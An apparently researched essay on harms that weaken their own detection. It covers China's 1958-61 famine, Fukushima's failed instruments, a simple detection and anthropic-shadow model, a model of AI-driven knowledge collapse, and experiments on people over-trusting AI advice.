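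*Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) traces the growing harvest claims that Chinese officials made to win favour in 1958. In June a commune in Henan province claimed a wheat yield equal to about 15 tonnes per hectare. By late September a claim from Qinghai was four times as high. The highest claim for rice, from Guangdong, was equal to about 450 tonnes per hectare, while Chinese farmers today harvest about 7. All 22 provinces in the paper's table overstated their output that year, by between 13% (Jilin) and 308% (Shandong).

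Leaders in Beijing knew that the reports were too high and tried to correct for it. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier in charge of agriculture, discounted the provincial claims and gave Mao an estimate of 425 million tonnes of grain, guaranteeing at least 375 million. A later recalculation puts the harvest at 200 million. Tan had no second source he could have used to work out how large the discount should be.

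The leaders acted on the false surplus. Mao proposed sowing less grain, and the sown area fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. Output dropped by 15% in 1959 while procurement rose by at least 10%. China exported 4.16 million tonnes of grain that year, more than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s.

### What happened to the correcting signal

Before the Great Leap Forward, Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, who ran economic planning, had argued for a slower pace. In 1958 Mao made them confess that this was an error, and several cautious provincial leaders lost their posts. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the false crop yields in a letter to Mao in 1959. Mao purged him, and local officials concluded that reporting the truth was dangerous.

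Fan and colleagues show that no other channel made up for their silence. The state had abolished private grain markets, so prices could not rise to signal a shortage. Newspapers celebrated record yields, and local officials staged leaders' inspection tours of the countryside. The National Bureau of Statistics had no field offices of its own, and its director advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their leaders but keep the true figures in case Beijing later asked for them. A few officials did report shortages in 1959. Beijing told them to find a solution, and some months later they wrote back that everything was under control.

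People in the villages could see the famine, but the fifth step in the chain of detection, a report that others receive and believe, had failed. *The Other China* (London and London, 1976) collects interviews with refugees in Hong Kong, including a medical assistant whose health station had surveyed the surrounding villages for the critically ill. Not everyone who saw the dying could name its cause, though. A peasant from Guangdong told the Londons that people had not really died of hunger, only swollen up, fallen sick and "died of the sickness".

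### Why the best farmland starved

Procurement had problems besides false reports. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) estimate that procurement left rural people with about 2,329 calories a head per day from the 1959 harvest. About 804 would have kept them alive, and 1,871 would have supported heavy labour and healthy children. The countryside as a whole therefore seems to have kept enough food. Yet death rates were higher in the provinces that grew more grain per person, a pattern they find in no other years.

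They attribute it to the state's quotas, which fixed in advance how much grain each region owed, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from productive regions. Suppose a person needs 25 units of grain to survive. A rich region expects to grow 200 units per person and owes 140, while a poor one expects 100 and owes 40, so each plans to keep 60. If both harvests fall short by a fifth, the rich region grows 160 and keeps 20, and the poor region grows 80 and keeps 40. People in the rich region starve, although the two regions together still have enough grain.

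Meng and colleagues calculate that this mechanism accounts for 32% to 43% of the deaths. It can operate even if nobody lies, because the quota cannot respond to bad news. Fan and colleagues object that quotas had responded to bad news before. After the 1954 floods, Beijing cut Hubei's procurement from 1.95 to 1.5 million tonnes and sent grain in. Across provinces, a poor harvest generally meant lower procurement in every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960. They argue that the system became rigid in those two years because Beijing did not know what the harvests were.

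The two accounts are more compatible than either suggests. A quota based on past output is dangerous after any sudden fall, and far more so when officials hide the fall. The estimate of ample food in the countryside is less certain because it rests on official output figures. Cormac Ó Gráda, a historian of famine, points out that if those figures still contain some of the Leap's exaggeration, or count unhusked grain, the margin was much narrower. Ó Gráda (2011), in *Great Leap into Famine*, also stresses how poor China was to begin with.

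### Did Beijing really not know?

Nobody recorded what Mao believed month by month, so Fan and colleagues infer it from two flows of grain. Beijing decided how much grain left each province, while provincial officials decided how much to sell back to hungry peasants. After 1958, Beijing saw few of the resale figures. In data covering 1954 to 1966, provinces with worse famine sold back more grain in 1959, but Beijing did not favour those provinces in its transfers until 1961. This gap suggests that provincial officials knew about the famine before Beijing did.

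The data would show the same pattern if the government had known about the famine but put exports and the cities first. Dikötter argues in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* that this happened, and that Mao received many reports, knew of the horror and pressed for still more grain. Zhou (2016), in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence*, concludes from state archives that the Leap's failure was quickly evident and purposely ignored. Fan and colleagues reply that a party whose support came from peasants had no reason to let millions of them die, and that Mao eventually reversed most of his policies.

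Leaders probably knew that people were starving somewhere but not how many. Peng was willing to risk his career over the false harvest reports, yet his letter did not mention famine. Ó Gráda notes that even Dikötter's narrative can plausibly be read as showing that leaders were slow to grasp the scale of the disaster. Wilful blindness is also possible, and the grain data cannot distinguish it from ignorance.

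A disaster too large for one prefecture to hide, followed by visits that bypassed the hierarchy, broke the silence. At least a million people died in Xinyang, in Henan, between October 1959 and April 1960, while local leaders covered up the deaths and stopped refugees from leaving. Mao did not hear of it until October 1960. He then sent colleagues into the provinces and asked his own bodyguards to go home and tell him what they saw. Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader, spent two months in his native Hunan in early 1961. Meng and colleagues date the first systematic response earlier, to the summer of 1960. Grain imports rose from 66,000 tonnes in 1960 to 5.8 million in 1961. By Fan and colleagues' count, deaths fell from about 10 million to about 2 million, although the countryside had even less grain left per person in 1961 than before. The state therefore had the means to save a great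 many of the people who died during the delay.

### Counting the dead afterwards

The outside world took much longer to recognize the famine. L. La Dany, who edited a newsletter on China in Hong Kong, used letters and refugees' accounts to estimate as early as 1962 that 50 million people had died. He also noticed that food parcels mailed from Hong Kong to relatives on the mainland had risen from 870,000 in 1959 to 3.7 million in 1961, a figure that did not depend on reports from commune officials. According to the Carnegie Council's later introduction to London and London, many China specialists read the two researchers' reports avidly, but the mainstream press mostly ignored them. An eminent Harvard scholar wrote in 1969 that good public policy had prevented millions of deaths.

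Local officials could alter harvest reports during the famine, but demographers established its scale in the 1980s from sources those officials had not written. Peng (1987), in *Demographic Consequences of the Great Leap Forward in China's Provinces*, relied mainly on a 1982 fertility survey, which showed the average number of births per woman up to age 39 falling from about 5.6 before the Leap to 3.06 in 1961. *Famine in China, 1958-61* (1984) estimated almost 30 million premature deaths. Meng and colleagues later used the 1990 census, which counted conspicuously few surviving people born during the famine.

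Estimates of the famine's death toll still run from 16.5 million to 45 million, partly because the baseline is missing. Peng cites an estimate that China registered only about 64% of deaths between 1958 and 1962, so demographers have to correct the total and then subtract the deaths that would have occurred anyway. With a population of roughly 650 million, each extra death per thousand in the assumed normal rate lowers a three-year toll by about 2 million. Ó Gráda doubts Dikötter's figure of 45 million largely because it assumes a normal death rate of 10 per thousand, which he finds implausibly low for so poor a country. Specialist demographers had proposed 18 to 32.5 million, and that range seems safer.

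The Great Leap caused both the famine and most of the silence about it, but the famine probably made the silence worse as it grew. An official who had claimed a record harvest in 1958 could hardly report starvation a year later without exposing his own lie, and each month of deaths gave him more to hide. Hunger also left some people too weak to carry news. A peasant from Fujian had heard of places where people could not even walk to collect relief food.

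### Amartya Sen's argument about a free press

In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (Sen, 1999), the economist Amartya Sen concluded from cases like this one that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. By his account, India had famines under British rule as late as 1943 but none after independence, although it remained very poor. China was doing better economically than India in many ways, but it left its disastrous policies uncorrected for three years.

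The argument is partly about incentives and partly about information. A government that faces elections and hostile newspapers suffers politically for a famine, so it tries to prevent one. Free news also informs the government. Sen (1998) says in *Insurance Against Famine* that the lack of free news misled the Chinese government itself, which at one point believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did.

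Critics have mostly challenged Sen's rule with counterexamples. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) argues that the Indian state of Bihar suffered a famine in 1966–67 under a democratic government with a free press. Others point to Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, both electoral democracies. Sen can answer that these famines were not "substantial" or that the press was not free enough, but each such answer makes the rule harder to test. *Famine mortality, rational political inactivity, and international food aid* (Plümper and Neumayer, 2007) instead addresses governments' incentives, arguing that letting people die can be entirely rational for a government that wants to maximize its political support.

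These objections apply more to Sen's claim about incentives than to his claim about information. In Niger in 2005, aid agencies and foreign reporters described the hunger while the president denied it, so people had detected the harm but the government still failed to respond. China's record complicates the claim about information too, because the same one-party state, with no free press, had noticed the floods of 1954 and 1956 and sent relief. Honest reports from officials were enough to detect a disaster until Mao made honesty dangerous. A free press is valuable because it can keep reporting when officials are afraid to, but only if it has reporters in the affected area, and newspaper closures put that in doubt even in democracies.

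### Fukushima's lost instruments

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 shut down the three reactors then running at Fukushima Daiichi, as designed, and cut the plant's connection to the electricity grid. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so the reactors still needed cooling, and emergency diesel generators started up to power it. About fifty minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami flooded most of the generators and much of the switchgear that distributed their power. The water also disabled the batteries that powered the instruments in Units 1 and 2.

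The control room shared by those two units went dark, and operators could no longer read the water level or pressure in the reactors. They collected batteries from vehicles on the site and wired them to the instrument panels to restore a few readings.

The worst confusion was over Unit 1's isolation condenser, a backup system that cools steam from the reactor without needing pumps. Its designers made the valves close if they lost control power, because a lost signal could mean a broken pipe. The flood therefore probably shut off the cooling and put out the indicator lights that would have shown the valves closing. For hours, managers at the site and in Tokyo believed the condenser was running. The Japanese government's investigation committee singled out this mistake in its 2011 and 2012 reports.

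A gauge reading then made matters worse. At about 9.20 that evening the operators recovered a water-level reading for Unit 1 that showed the water about 20 centimetres above the top of the fuel. Later analysis by the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), indicates that the water had dropped below the top of the fuel about three hours earlier and that the fuel was melting.

The gauge compares the pressure of the water in the reactor with the pressure of a column of water in a separate pipe, which is supposed to stay full. A smaller difference means a higher water level in the reactor. As the reactor overheated, the area around the pipe became so hot that water in the column boiled away. The column's pressure fell, the difference shrank, and the gauge indicated more water than there was. Here the harm damaged the second step of the chain, the instrument, and the damage grew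 with the overheating. The error also made the reactor seem safer than it was.

### Common-cause failure

However, the tsunami, not the melting fuel, disabled most of the systems that the operators lost at Fukushima. The same flood knocked out the cooling, the backup power and the instruments that would have shown that both had failed.

Engineers install spares to guard against breakdowns, but spares multiply safety only when they fail independently. Suppose a generator fails to start once in 100 attempts. Two independent generators will both fail once in 10,000. If both sit in a basement with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flood that disables everything in it, the chance of losing both rises to about 1 in 900, and a third generator there barely improves it. Fukushima Daiichi had thirteen emergency generators. The one that kept supplying power belonged to Unit 6, and it saved Units 5 and 6. It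 was air-cooled, so it didn't need seawater pumps, and it stood above the floodwater.

Safety engineers want protective equipment to be in a different place from what it protects, work on a different principle and use a different power source. American rules for reactor design require the system that shuts a reactor down to be separate from the system that controls it, so that a fault in the control system doesn't disable the shutdown system. Independence costs money and is never complete, since everything at a plant shares the same site and management. In 2012, the commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima accident man-made because the company and its regulators had known of the risks and failed to act. It also did not rule out that the earthquake had damaged Unit 1 before the tsunami arrived, which the government's committee thought unlikely.

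China's central government had a similar problem with harvest figures in 1959. Every province sent reports, but they all came through officials who feared the same punishment, so twenty reports were hardly better evidence than one.

### What gave the meltdown away

Within hours, readings from other instruments at Fukushima conflicted with the water-level gauge. Around midnight on the first day, a reading taken with power from a small portable generator showed that the pressure in Unit 1's containment, the steel vessel around the reactor, was above its design limit. Radiation in the buildings was also rising. Neither was consistent with the fuel being safely under water, and managers began preparing to release the pressure.

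Outside the plant, the earthquake and tsunami had disabled nearly all of Fukushima prefecture's fixed radiation monitors. American aircraft began mapping the contamination within a week, and stations far from Japan that were built to detect nuclear weapons tests picked up the radioactive release.

TEPCO did not publicly admit that fuel had melted until May, when workers entered Unit 1, recalibrated the gauge and found the water more than five metres below where the top of the fuel should have been. Suppression caused part of that delay. A panel commissioned by TEPCO reported in 2016 that the company's president had told staff not to use the term "core meltdown". In 2015 researchers placed detectors outside the building to record muons, cosmic-ray particles that pass through concrete but tend to be stopped by dense uranium. The images showed almost no fuel left where the core had been.

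## When does a harm grow faster than the ability to detect it?

A small model can show when further growth in a harm damages the detectors more than it strengthens the signal. The model's numbers are illustrative, so it is not evidence about lead, famine or AI.

### A model of detection

Let h be the size of a harm that rises evenly from 0 to 1 over T years. If the harm did not affect detection, people would find it at a yearly rate of a·h, where a is the rate for the fully grown harm. To include damage to detection, the model multiplies this rate by (1 − h)^m, where a larger m means more severe damage. When m = 0, there is no damage. A half-grown harm removes half of the detection capacity when m = 1 and about 94% when m = 4.

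Over the whole period, the rate a·h·(1 − h)^m adds up to aT/((m+1)(m+2)), so the chance that somebody has found the harm by year T is 1 − exp(−aT/((m+1)(m+2))). If aT = 6 and the harm takes 30 years to grow, undamaged detectors would need about five years, on average, to find it at full size.

| Damage to detection | Chance of detection by year T | Size of harm when the detection rate peaks | Chance of detection in the second half, if missed in the first |
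|---|---|---|---|
| None (m = 0) | 95% | full size | 89% |
| Moderate (m = 1) | 63% | half | 39% |
| Severe (m = 4) | 18% | one fifth | 2% |
| Severe, but a quarter of capacity is independent of the harm | 59% | full size | 44% |

The detection rate peaks when h = 1/(m+1). When the harm grows by 1%, the signal also grows by 1%, but detection capacity shrinks by about m·h/(1 − h) per cent. These two effects cancel at the peak. With m = 4, the peak comes six years into the thirty. After that, the harm grows and becomes harder to find every year, so the best chance of catching it comes early, while it still looks minor.

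Suppose total capacity stays the same but a quarter of it is independent, meaning the harm cannot damage it. The detection rate becomes a·h·(0.25 + 0.75(1 − h)^4), which never falls as h grows, so the harm never outgrows detection. An independent share of about 18% would be enough for that. Adding more vulnerable detectors works less well. Quadrupling their capacity raises the chance of detection from 18% to 55%, while making a quarter of the existing capacity independent raises it to 59%.

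These results depend heavily on m, which nobody has measured for any real harm. The model probably also overstates how easy early detection is, because ordinary variation can hide a small harm. If the harm is undetectable until it reaches a fifth of its full size, the chance of detection drops from 18% to 12% for m = 4 but hardly changes for m = 0.

Other simplifications make the model too pessimistic. Detectors often improve for reasons unrelated to the harm, and few harms would destroy detection completely, as the modeled harm does at full size. If a tenth of detection capacity survives, the chance for m = 4 rises to 38%. The model also treats detection as a single event rather than a chain of steps, which could bias it in either direction.

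### What silence proves

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a harm is under way, and suppose society raises a false alarm 2% of the time when no harm exists. How much should T years without an alarm reassure them?

If the harm does not affect detection, people would find a real harm 95% of the time, so silence is strong evidence against harm. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, lowers the probability of harm from 30% to about 2%, which is 0.3 × 0.05 divided by (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.98). With m = 4, people would miss a real harm 82% of the time, and the same calculation lowers it only to 26%, so silence is almost worthless as evidence.

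An alarm is still informative because false alarms are rare. With m = 4, it raises belief in the harm from 30% to about 80%. Alarms lose this value if false alarms become common, for instance in a flood of plausible claims like the one Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, belief in a harm with m = 4 would be about 28% after an alarm and about 30% after silence, so neither would be much evidence.

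Even with m = 4, silence slightly lowers belief in the harm. It could raise belief only if a harmed society were less likely to raise a true alarm than a healthy one is to raise a false one. With the numbers used here, that would take an m of 16 or more. Anyone who reads silence as a sign of concealment is assuming damage at least that severe.

Often nobody knows which kind of harm to expect. If m = 0 and m = 4 are equally likely, silence lowers the probability of harm from 30% to 16%. About 94% of that remaining probability is for the kind that damages detection (m = 4). A long quiet period is therefore fairly strong evidence against easily detected harms but only weak evidence against the others.

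### Why known precedents reassure too much

The same arithmetic skews the historical record. Suppose harms with m = 0 and harms with m = 4 are equally common. People find 95% of the first kind and 18% of the second, so about 84% of recorded harms will be the easily detected kind. Someone who used the record to estimate how often societies catch such harms would get about 83%, but the true rate is 57%.

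*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) gives an everyday example of the same bias. David seeks out ten centenarians who follow a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has died of a heart attack. This tells him almost nothing about the diet, because he chose people who had lived to 100. If he had picked ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, he would have learned a good deal. A historian who collects past harms has the same problem as David with his centenarians, because she can collect only the harms that somebody found. Lead pollution is on her list partly because a geochemist dating the Earth needed unusually clean samples.

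She can't work out the true mix of harms from the recorded one without knowing how often people miss each kind, and the record doesn't contain that information.

### The anthropic shadow

Extinction is the extreme case, because a harm that kills everyone leaves nobody to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that this leads people to underestimate how often natural catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions happen, since they judge the frequency largely from traces on Earth. The "shadow" is the absence of very large, recent catastrophes from those traces, because if one had happened, nobody would be here to study it.

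In Ćirković and colleagues' simplest model, a catastrophe had a probability P of occurring during some past period, and humans had a probability Q of surviving it. Given that humans still exist, the probability that it occurred is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, this is about 9%, so survivors who estimate the danger from their past would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. They conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to wipe humanity out.

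In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle colliders were safe because the Earth and Moon had survived billions of years of more energetic collisions with cosmic rays. Ćirković and colleagues object that any observer would find that her planet had survived. They prefer evidence that doesn't depend on the Earth's survival. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom had used the ages of other planets to estimate that a collapse of the vacuum, which would destroy everything it reached, happens in our galaxy less than once in a billion years. Similarly, astronomers can count nearby asteroids with telescopes instead of relying on craters.

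Thomas thinks the shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risk, because survival is itself evidence. Suppose history has had ten periods, each with a 50% chance of catastrophe in a dangerous world and 5% in a safer one, and that humans have a 10% chance of surviving each catastrophe. A record with no catastrophes is about 613 times more likely in the safer world. If we take human survival for granted and consider only what survivors would see, the ratio is about 2.5 to 1. The two ratios differ by a factor of roughly 250 because humans were far more likely to survive in the safer world.

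As Ćirković and colleagues say, survivors in a dangerous world would tend to see a misleadingly calm past, but there would also be far fewer such survivors. Thomas argues that these two effects cancel, so over a long record the observed frequency of catastrophes is a fair guide to the true one. The main question is whether people may count their own existence as evidence. On Thomas's view, what matters is the evidence people actually have, even if they could not easily have had any other. That looks right as ordinary probability, though a short record is a weak guide on either view.

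The objection does not make silence more reassuring when a harm leaves people alive but less able to notice things. Our survival is evidence about asteroids because a large enough one would have killed us. A harm of the m = 4 kind leaves a living society whose record shows few signs of harm, and a healthy society's record would usually look the same. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues more generally that this kind of reasoning applies to anything a selection process may have filtered, not only to observers.

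For a self-concealing harm, the counterpart of survival is a detector that still works. If an independent test shows that the detectors are as good as they were, a harm that damages them cannot have gone far. Thomas's example of a fishing net is similar. A woman using a net with six-inch holes catches only large fish, so she learns nothing about small ones. But if she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that the pond has no small fish.

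### A model of AI and knowledge collapse

In the detection model, the harm grows by assumption. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model in which the growth results from people's own choices. The working paper is purely theoretical and has not been peer reviewed.

They divide knowledge into two kinds. General knowledge is what a community shares, such as how diseases work. Context-specific knowledge concerns one case, such as this patient's symptoms. They assume that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge, and that a person who works at a problem produces both. A doctor who puzzles over a difficult patient learns about that patient and adds slightly to medical knowledge. What she learns about the patient helps her make her own decision, but nearly all the benefit of what she adds to medical knowledge goes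 to others. General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes, so a community has to keep replenishing it.

In the model, AI advises doctors on individual cases. The advice improves the immediate decision but gives the doctor less reason to work through the problem herself, so she adds less to shared knowledge.

If X is the precision of general knowledge now, its precision X′ in the next period follows from

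1/X′ = 1/(X + λ·I·e) + Σ².

Here e is the effort each person makes, λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort yields, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, and Σ² is how much the world changes between periods.

What happens next depends on how sharply people cut their effort when its payoff falls. Acemoglu and colleagues measure this by an elasticity. If it is 4, a 1% fall in the payoff reduces effort by about 4%. Four is the critical value in their model because, when general knowledge is scarce, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity.

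Suppose knowledge halves, so the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, effort falls only to a half, which is more than enough for knowledge to recover. With an elasticity of 6, effort falls to an eighth, and knowledge keeps declining. The threshold of 4 depends on details of the model, such as how closely the effort people put into their own cases is tied to learning that others can use, so we shouldn't expect the real-world threshold to be exactly 4.

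With an elasticity below 4, general knowledge settles at a single positive level, which falls as AI becomes more accurate. With an elasticity above 4, a community keeps a high level of general knowledge if it starts above a tipping point, and otherwise loses all of it. More accurate AI raises the tipping point. Beyond a certain accuracy, every community ends with no general knowledge, however much it started with, a state the paper calls knowledge collapse.

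Welfare rises with AI accuracy at first and then falls. Low elasticity removes the tipping point, but in the basic model welfare still approaches zero as accuracy increases without limit.

Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that better sharing of what people learn always helps, and that a regulator could cap the accuracy of AI advice, after a temporary ban if general knowledge had already fallen too far. A summary from the MIT Stone Center calls the best level of accuracy a "sweet spot", but it may be hard to target safely. In the paper's limiting case of very large sharing capacity, with an elasticity above 4, the best accuracy is more than 80% of the accuracy that causes complete collapse. A regulator who overestimated the collapse point by a quarter could set the cap above the true one.

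In this model, each generation knows how much general knowledge it has inherited but lets it decline because no single person's effort would save it. The collapse is a problem of incentives, so perfect detection would not prevent it. But outsiders could easily miss it if they measured the wrong thing. Decisions improve at first, so an early study would find a benefit. Even after the collapse, the AI's advice on individual cases is as precise as ever, so a test of its accuracy would find nothing wrong, even though people had lost the general knowledge that made the advice usable. If people also needed that knowledge to notice the loss, the harm would conceal itself, but Acemoglu and colleagues do not model that step.

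### Objections to the knowledge-collapse model

The most serious objection in Kallel and El Louadi's *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) is that nobody has measured the elasticity the result depends on. It probably varies a lot, because licensing, liability and reputation keep doctors and engineers learning even when a machine answers well, while people doing unmonitored work may stop. However, Kallel and El Louadi define elasticity as the response of effort to AI accuracy, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues define it as the response of effort to its payoff. A measurement of the first could not be compared directly with the threshold of 4, which applies to the second.

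They also object that AI can produce general knowledge, as AlphaFold did by predicting protein structures. Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipated this with an extension in which AI adds a fixed amount to general knowledge each period. The stock of knowledge then never reaches zero, although more accurate AI still lowers it. Their paper does not consider a contribution that grows as AI improves. Kallel and El Louadi show in a simplified version of the model that such a contribution could reverse the result if it outweighed the effort that AI displaced. AI has recently been producing new mathematics, so the assumption of a fixed contribution may be the one most likely to fail, at least in fields where a machine can check the answers.

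Another of their criticisms seems mistaken. They write that the model's most distinctive prediction is that AI advice will eventually get worse, and that it would count against the model if this didn't happen. But the formal model treats the accuracy of the advice as fixed, so a finding that AI advice stays good would not count against the original model.

Kallel and El Louadi point out that people have worried about every new aid to thinking since Socrates complained about writing, and that these worries mostly proved wrong. This is a reasonable basis for scepticism, but the record of past alarms leaves out losses that nobody noticed. Their doubt about the accuracy cap is harder to answer. No company has a reason to make its product worse, and a government that acted alone would put its companies at a disadvantage.

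In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that each generation in the model consists of identical people who do not overlap with the next. She argues that including older people alongside the young would change the stability results. General knowledge already passes to later generations in the model, so overlap would mainly add people whose effort doesn't follow the immediate payoff. They might make a collapse slower or less likely, depending on how many of them there were and whether anyone learned from them.

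Sharing knowledge through AI does not always improve learning. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, studies AI systems that pool people's beliefs and feed them back. When such a system updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data improves learning across a broad range of circumstances. Systems trained on local or specialized data do improve learning, and replacing them with a single global system worsens it on at least one subject. A society that relied on one AI system to share its knowledge might therefore weaken the sharing that protects it in the knowledge-collapse model.

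The most direct evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer one another's questions. Kallel and El Louadi report that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, relative to comparable platforms and to regions with restricted access. Programmers may be reasoning less, or they may be doing the same reasoning in private chats, where researchers can't observe it. To tell these apart, Kallel and El Louadi suggest tracking what teams publish across several venues as they receive AI tools at different times. They would also count people who contribute less separately from people who stop, because they expect a collapse to come mainly from people stopping.

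## Does relying on AI weaken people's ability to notice errors and losses?

In experiments, people who can consult an AI accept many of its mistakes and feel more confident in their answers than people working alone. There is much less evidence that AI use also weakens their skills, and the studies so far are too short to show whether anyone permanently loses the ability to notice errors.

People who rely on AI may lose skills they stop practising, accept wrong output, and misjudge how well they are doing. Writers on the subject often treat these three claims as one. Suppose a bookkeeper hands her monthly accounts to an AI. After a year she might be unable to do them herself, or she might sign off a false total. If she suspects either problem, she can fix it fairly easily by practising or asking a colleague to check, but she will do neither if she believes her work has never been better.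 Misjudgment therefore matters most for detection, because it hides the other two problems from the person best placed to report them.

### Programmers who thought AI had saved them time

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial by METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. The trial compared how much programmers thought AI helped them and how much it actually did. The 16 programmers had worked for an average of five years on the software projects used in the trial. They listed 246 real jobs that their projects needed, averaging about two hours each, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each job. Because they listed the jobs before the coin flips, they couldn't redefine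 a job to suit the tool.

Before starting, the programmers forecast that AI would cut the time a job took by 24%. After finishing, they estimated that AI had cut the time by 20%, but it had actually increased it by 19%.

The programmers' forecasts for individual jobs correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they knew roughly which jobs were long. They also supplied the main measurements by reporting how long they had spent on each job, and METR used screen recordings as a check. Their own records therefore contained the evidence against their belief. But each programmer did each job only once, either with AI or without it, and had only about 15 jobs of very unequal length, which is too few for one person to see a 19% difference. No programmer could make the comparison, the third step in the chain of detection, alone. The trial made it by pooling the data from all 16.

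The programmers held the mistaken belief before they began, so the trial does not show that using AI damaged their judgment. Economists and machine-learning experts, who did none of the jobs, predicted even larger time savings of 39% and 38%. The trial does show that many hours of use barely corrected the programmers' belief. One possible reason is that some of them found the work less effortful with AI and may have mistaken ease for speed. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible on the screen.

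The study's main weakness is its narrow setting. Its sixteen participants worked on large, mature projects they knew thoroughly, where AI has least to offer, and the true slowdown could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. Becker and colleagues warn that AI may well speed up work on new or unfamiliar code, and that better systems might speed up even these programmers. METR's follow-up had trouble with selection effects, and METR described some of the results as "very weak evidence", as quoted in *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming. The slowdown may therefore be out of date.

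AI may still feel more helpful to programmers than it is. *Vibe Coding* cites data on 22,000 developers up to May 2026 from Faros AI, a company that sells software for monitoring engineering teams. Individual gains persisted, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per proposed change all grew several times faster. The data are observational, so they can't show that AI was the cause. If the figures are accurate, a programmer who feels faster may be correct about her own work but unaware of the extra work she has created for her reviewer.

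### Fewer people admit that they don't know

Investigations often start when someone admits to not knowing something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants, on whether AI makes people less likely to admit this. Participants were asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that online text seldom mentions, so that the AI model they used would nearly always be wrong. If people deferred to it, good advice could not be the reason.

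In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers written in advance. The figures were then 44% without AI and 3% with it.

Another experiment, with 812 people, also measured confidence. Half of the participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

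| Condition | Questions declined | Correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no stakes | 17% | 28% | 29.6 |
| AI available, no stakes | 1% | 10% | 75.9 |
| No AI, stakes | 21% | 33% | 37.7 |
| AI available, stakes | 2% | 17% | 73.5 |

If we read confidence as the percentage chance of being right, people without AI and without stakes judged themselves almost perfectly, while people with AI overestimated themselves by about 66 points. Unlike METR's trial, this experiment randomly assigned people to have AI or not and compared how they assessed themselves, so it is better evidence that AI itself distorts self-assessment.

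Stakes made people consult the AI slightly less often and get more answers right, but in this experiment they hardly made people decline to answer more often. When the researchers reminded participants of the stakes before every question, the share of questions that people with AI declined to answer rose from 2% to 8%, still far below the 41% among people without it. In the last experiment the AI's answer appeared unasked, as summaries now do in search engines, and the results were much the same. AI and stakes affected declining largely independently, although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would blunt the effect of stakes.

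The researchers rigged the AI to give wrong answers, so the experiments measure how people behave when AI is wrong, not how often it is wrong. Most people reasonably expect a chatbot to be right more often than not. Three more advanced models that Marcoccia and colleagues tried all failed the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. Someone who deferred to one of those models could easily have scored better than someone who kept declining to answer. People may also be more willing to admit ignorance when more than 10 cents depends on it.

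### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three experiments, in which a total of 1,372 participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles have an obvious but wrong answer. (In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.) Shaw and Nave secretly instructed an AI assistant to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong one to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation each time.

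In the first experiment, 359 people answered questions in a laboratory, some with access to AI. Those without AI answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with AI answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the questions, and when it gave them a wrong answer they followed it 79.8% of the time. Their confidence averaged 77%, compared with 65.3% without AI, even though about half of the AI's answers were wrong. Confidence did not fall reliably among people who happened to receive more wrong answers from the AI.

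The figure of 79.8% overstates the AI's effect, because many of the people who followed it would probably have been wrong anyway. More than half of the unaided answers were wrong, and the faulty assistant offered the mistake that people already tend to make. If those who consulted it were about as able as the rest, they would have answered roughly 46% of these questions correctly alone, but with the faulty AI they answered at most 20% correctly. That would mean the AI turned at least a quarter of the answers from right to wrong. Shaw and Nave's measure also counts it as surrender when a person thinks the puzzle through and makes the same mistake as the AI.

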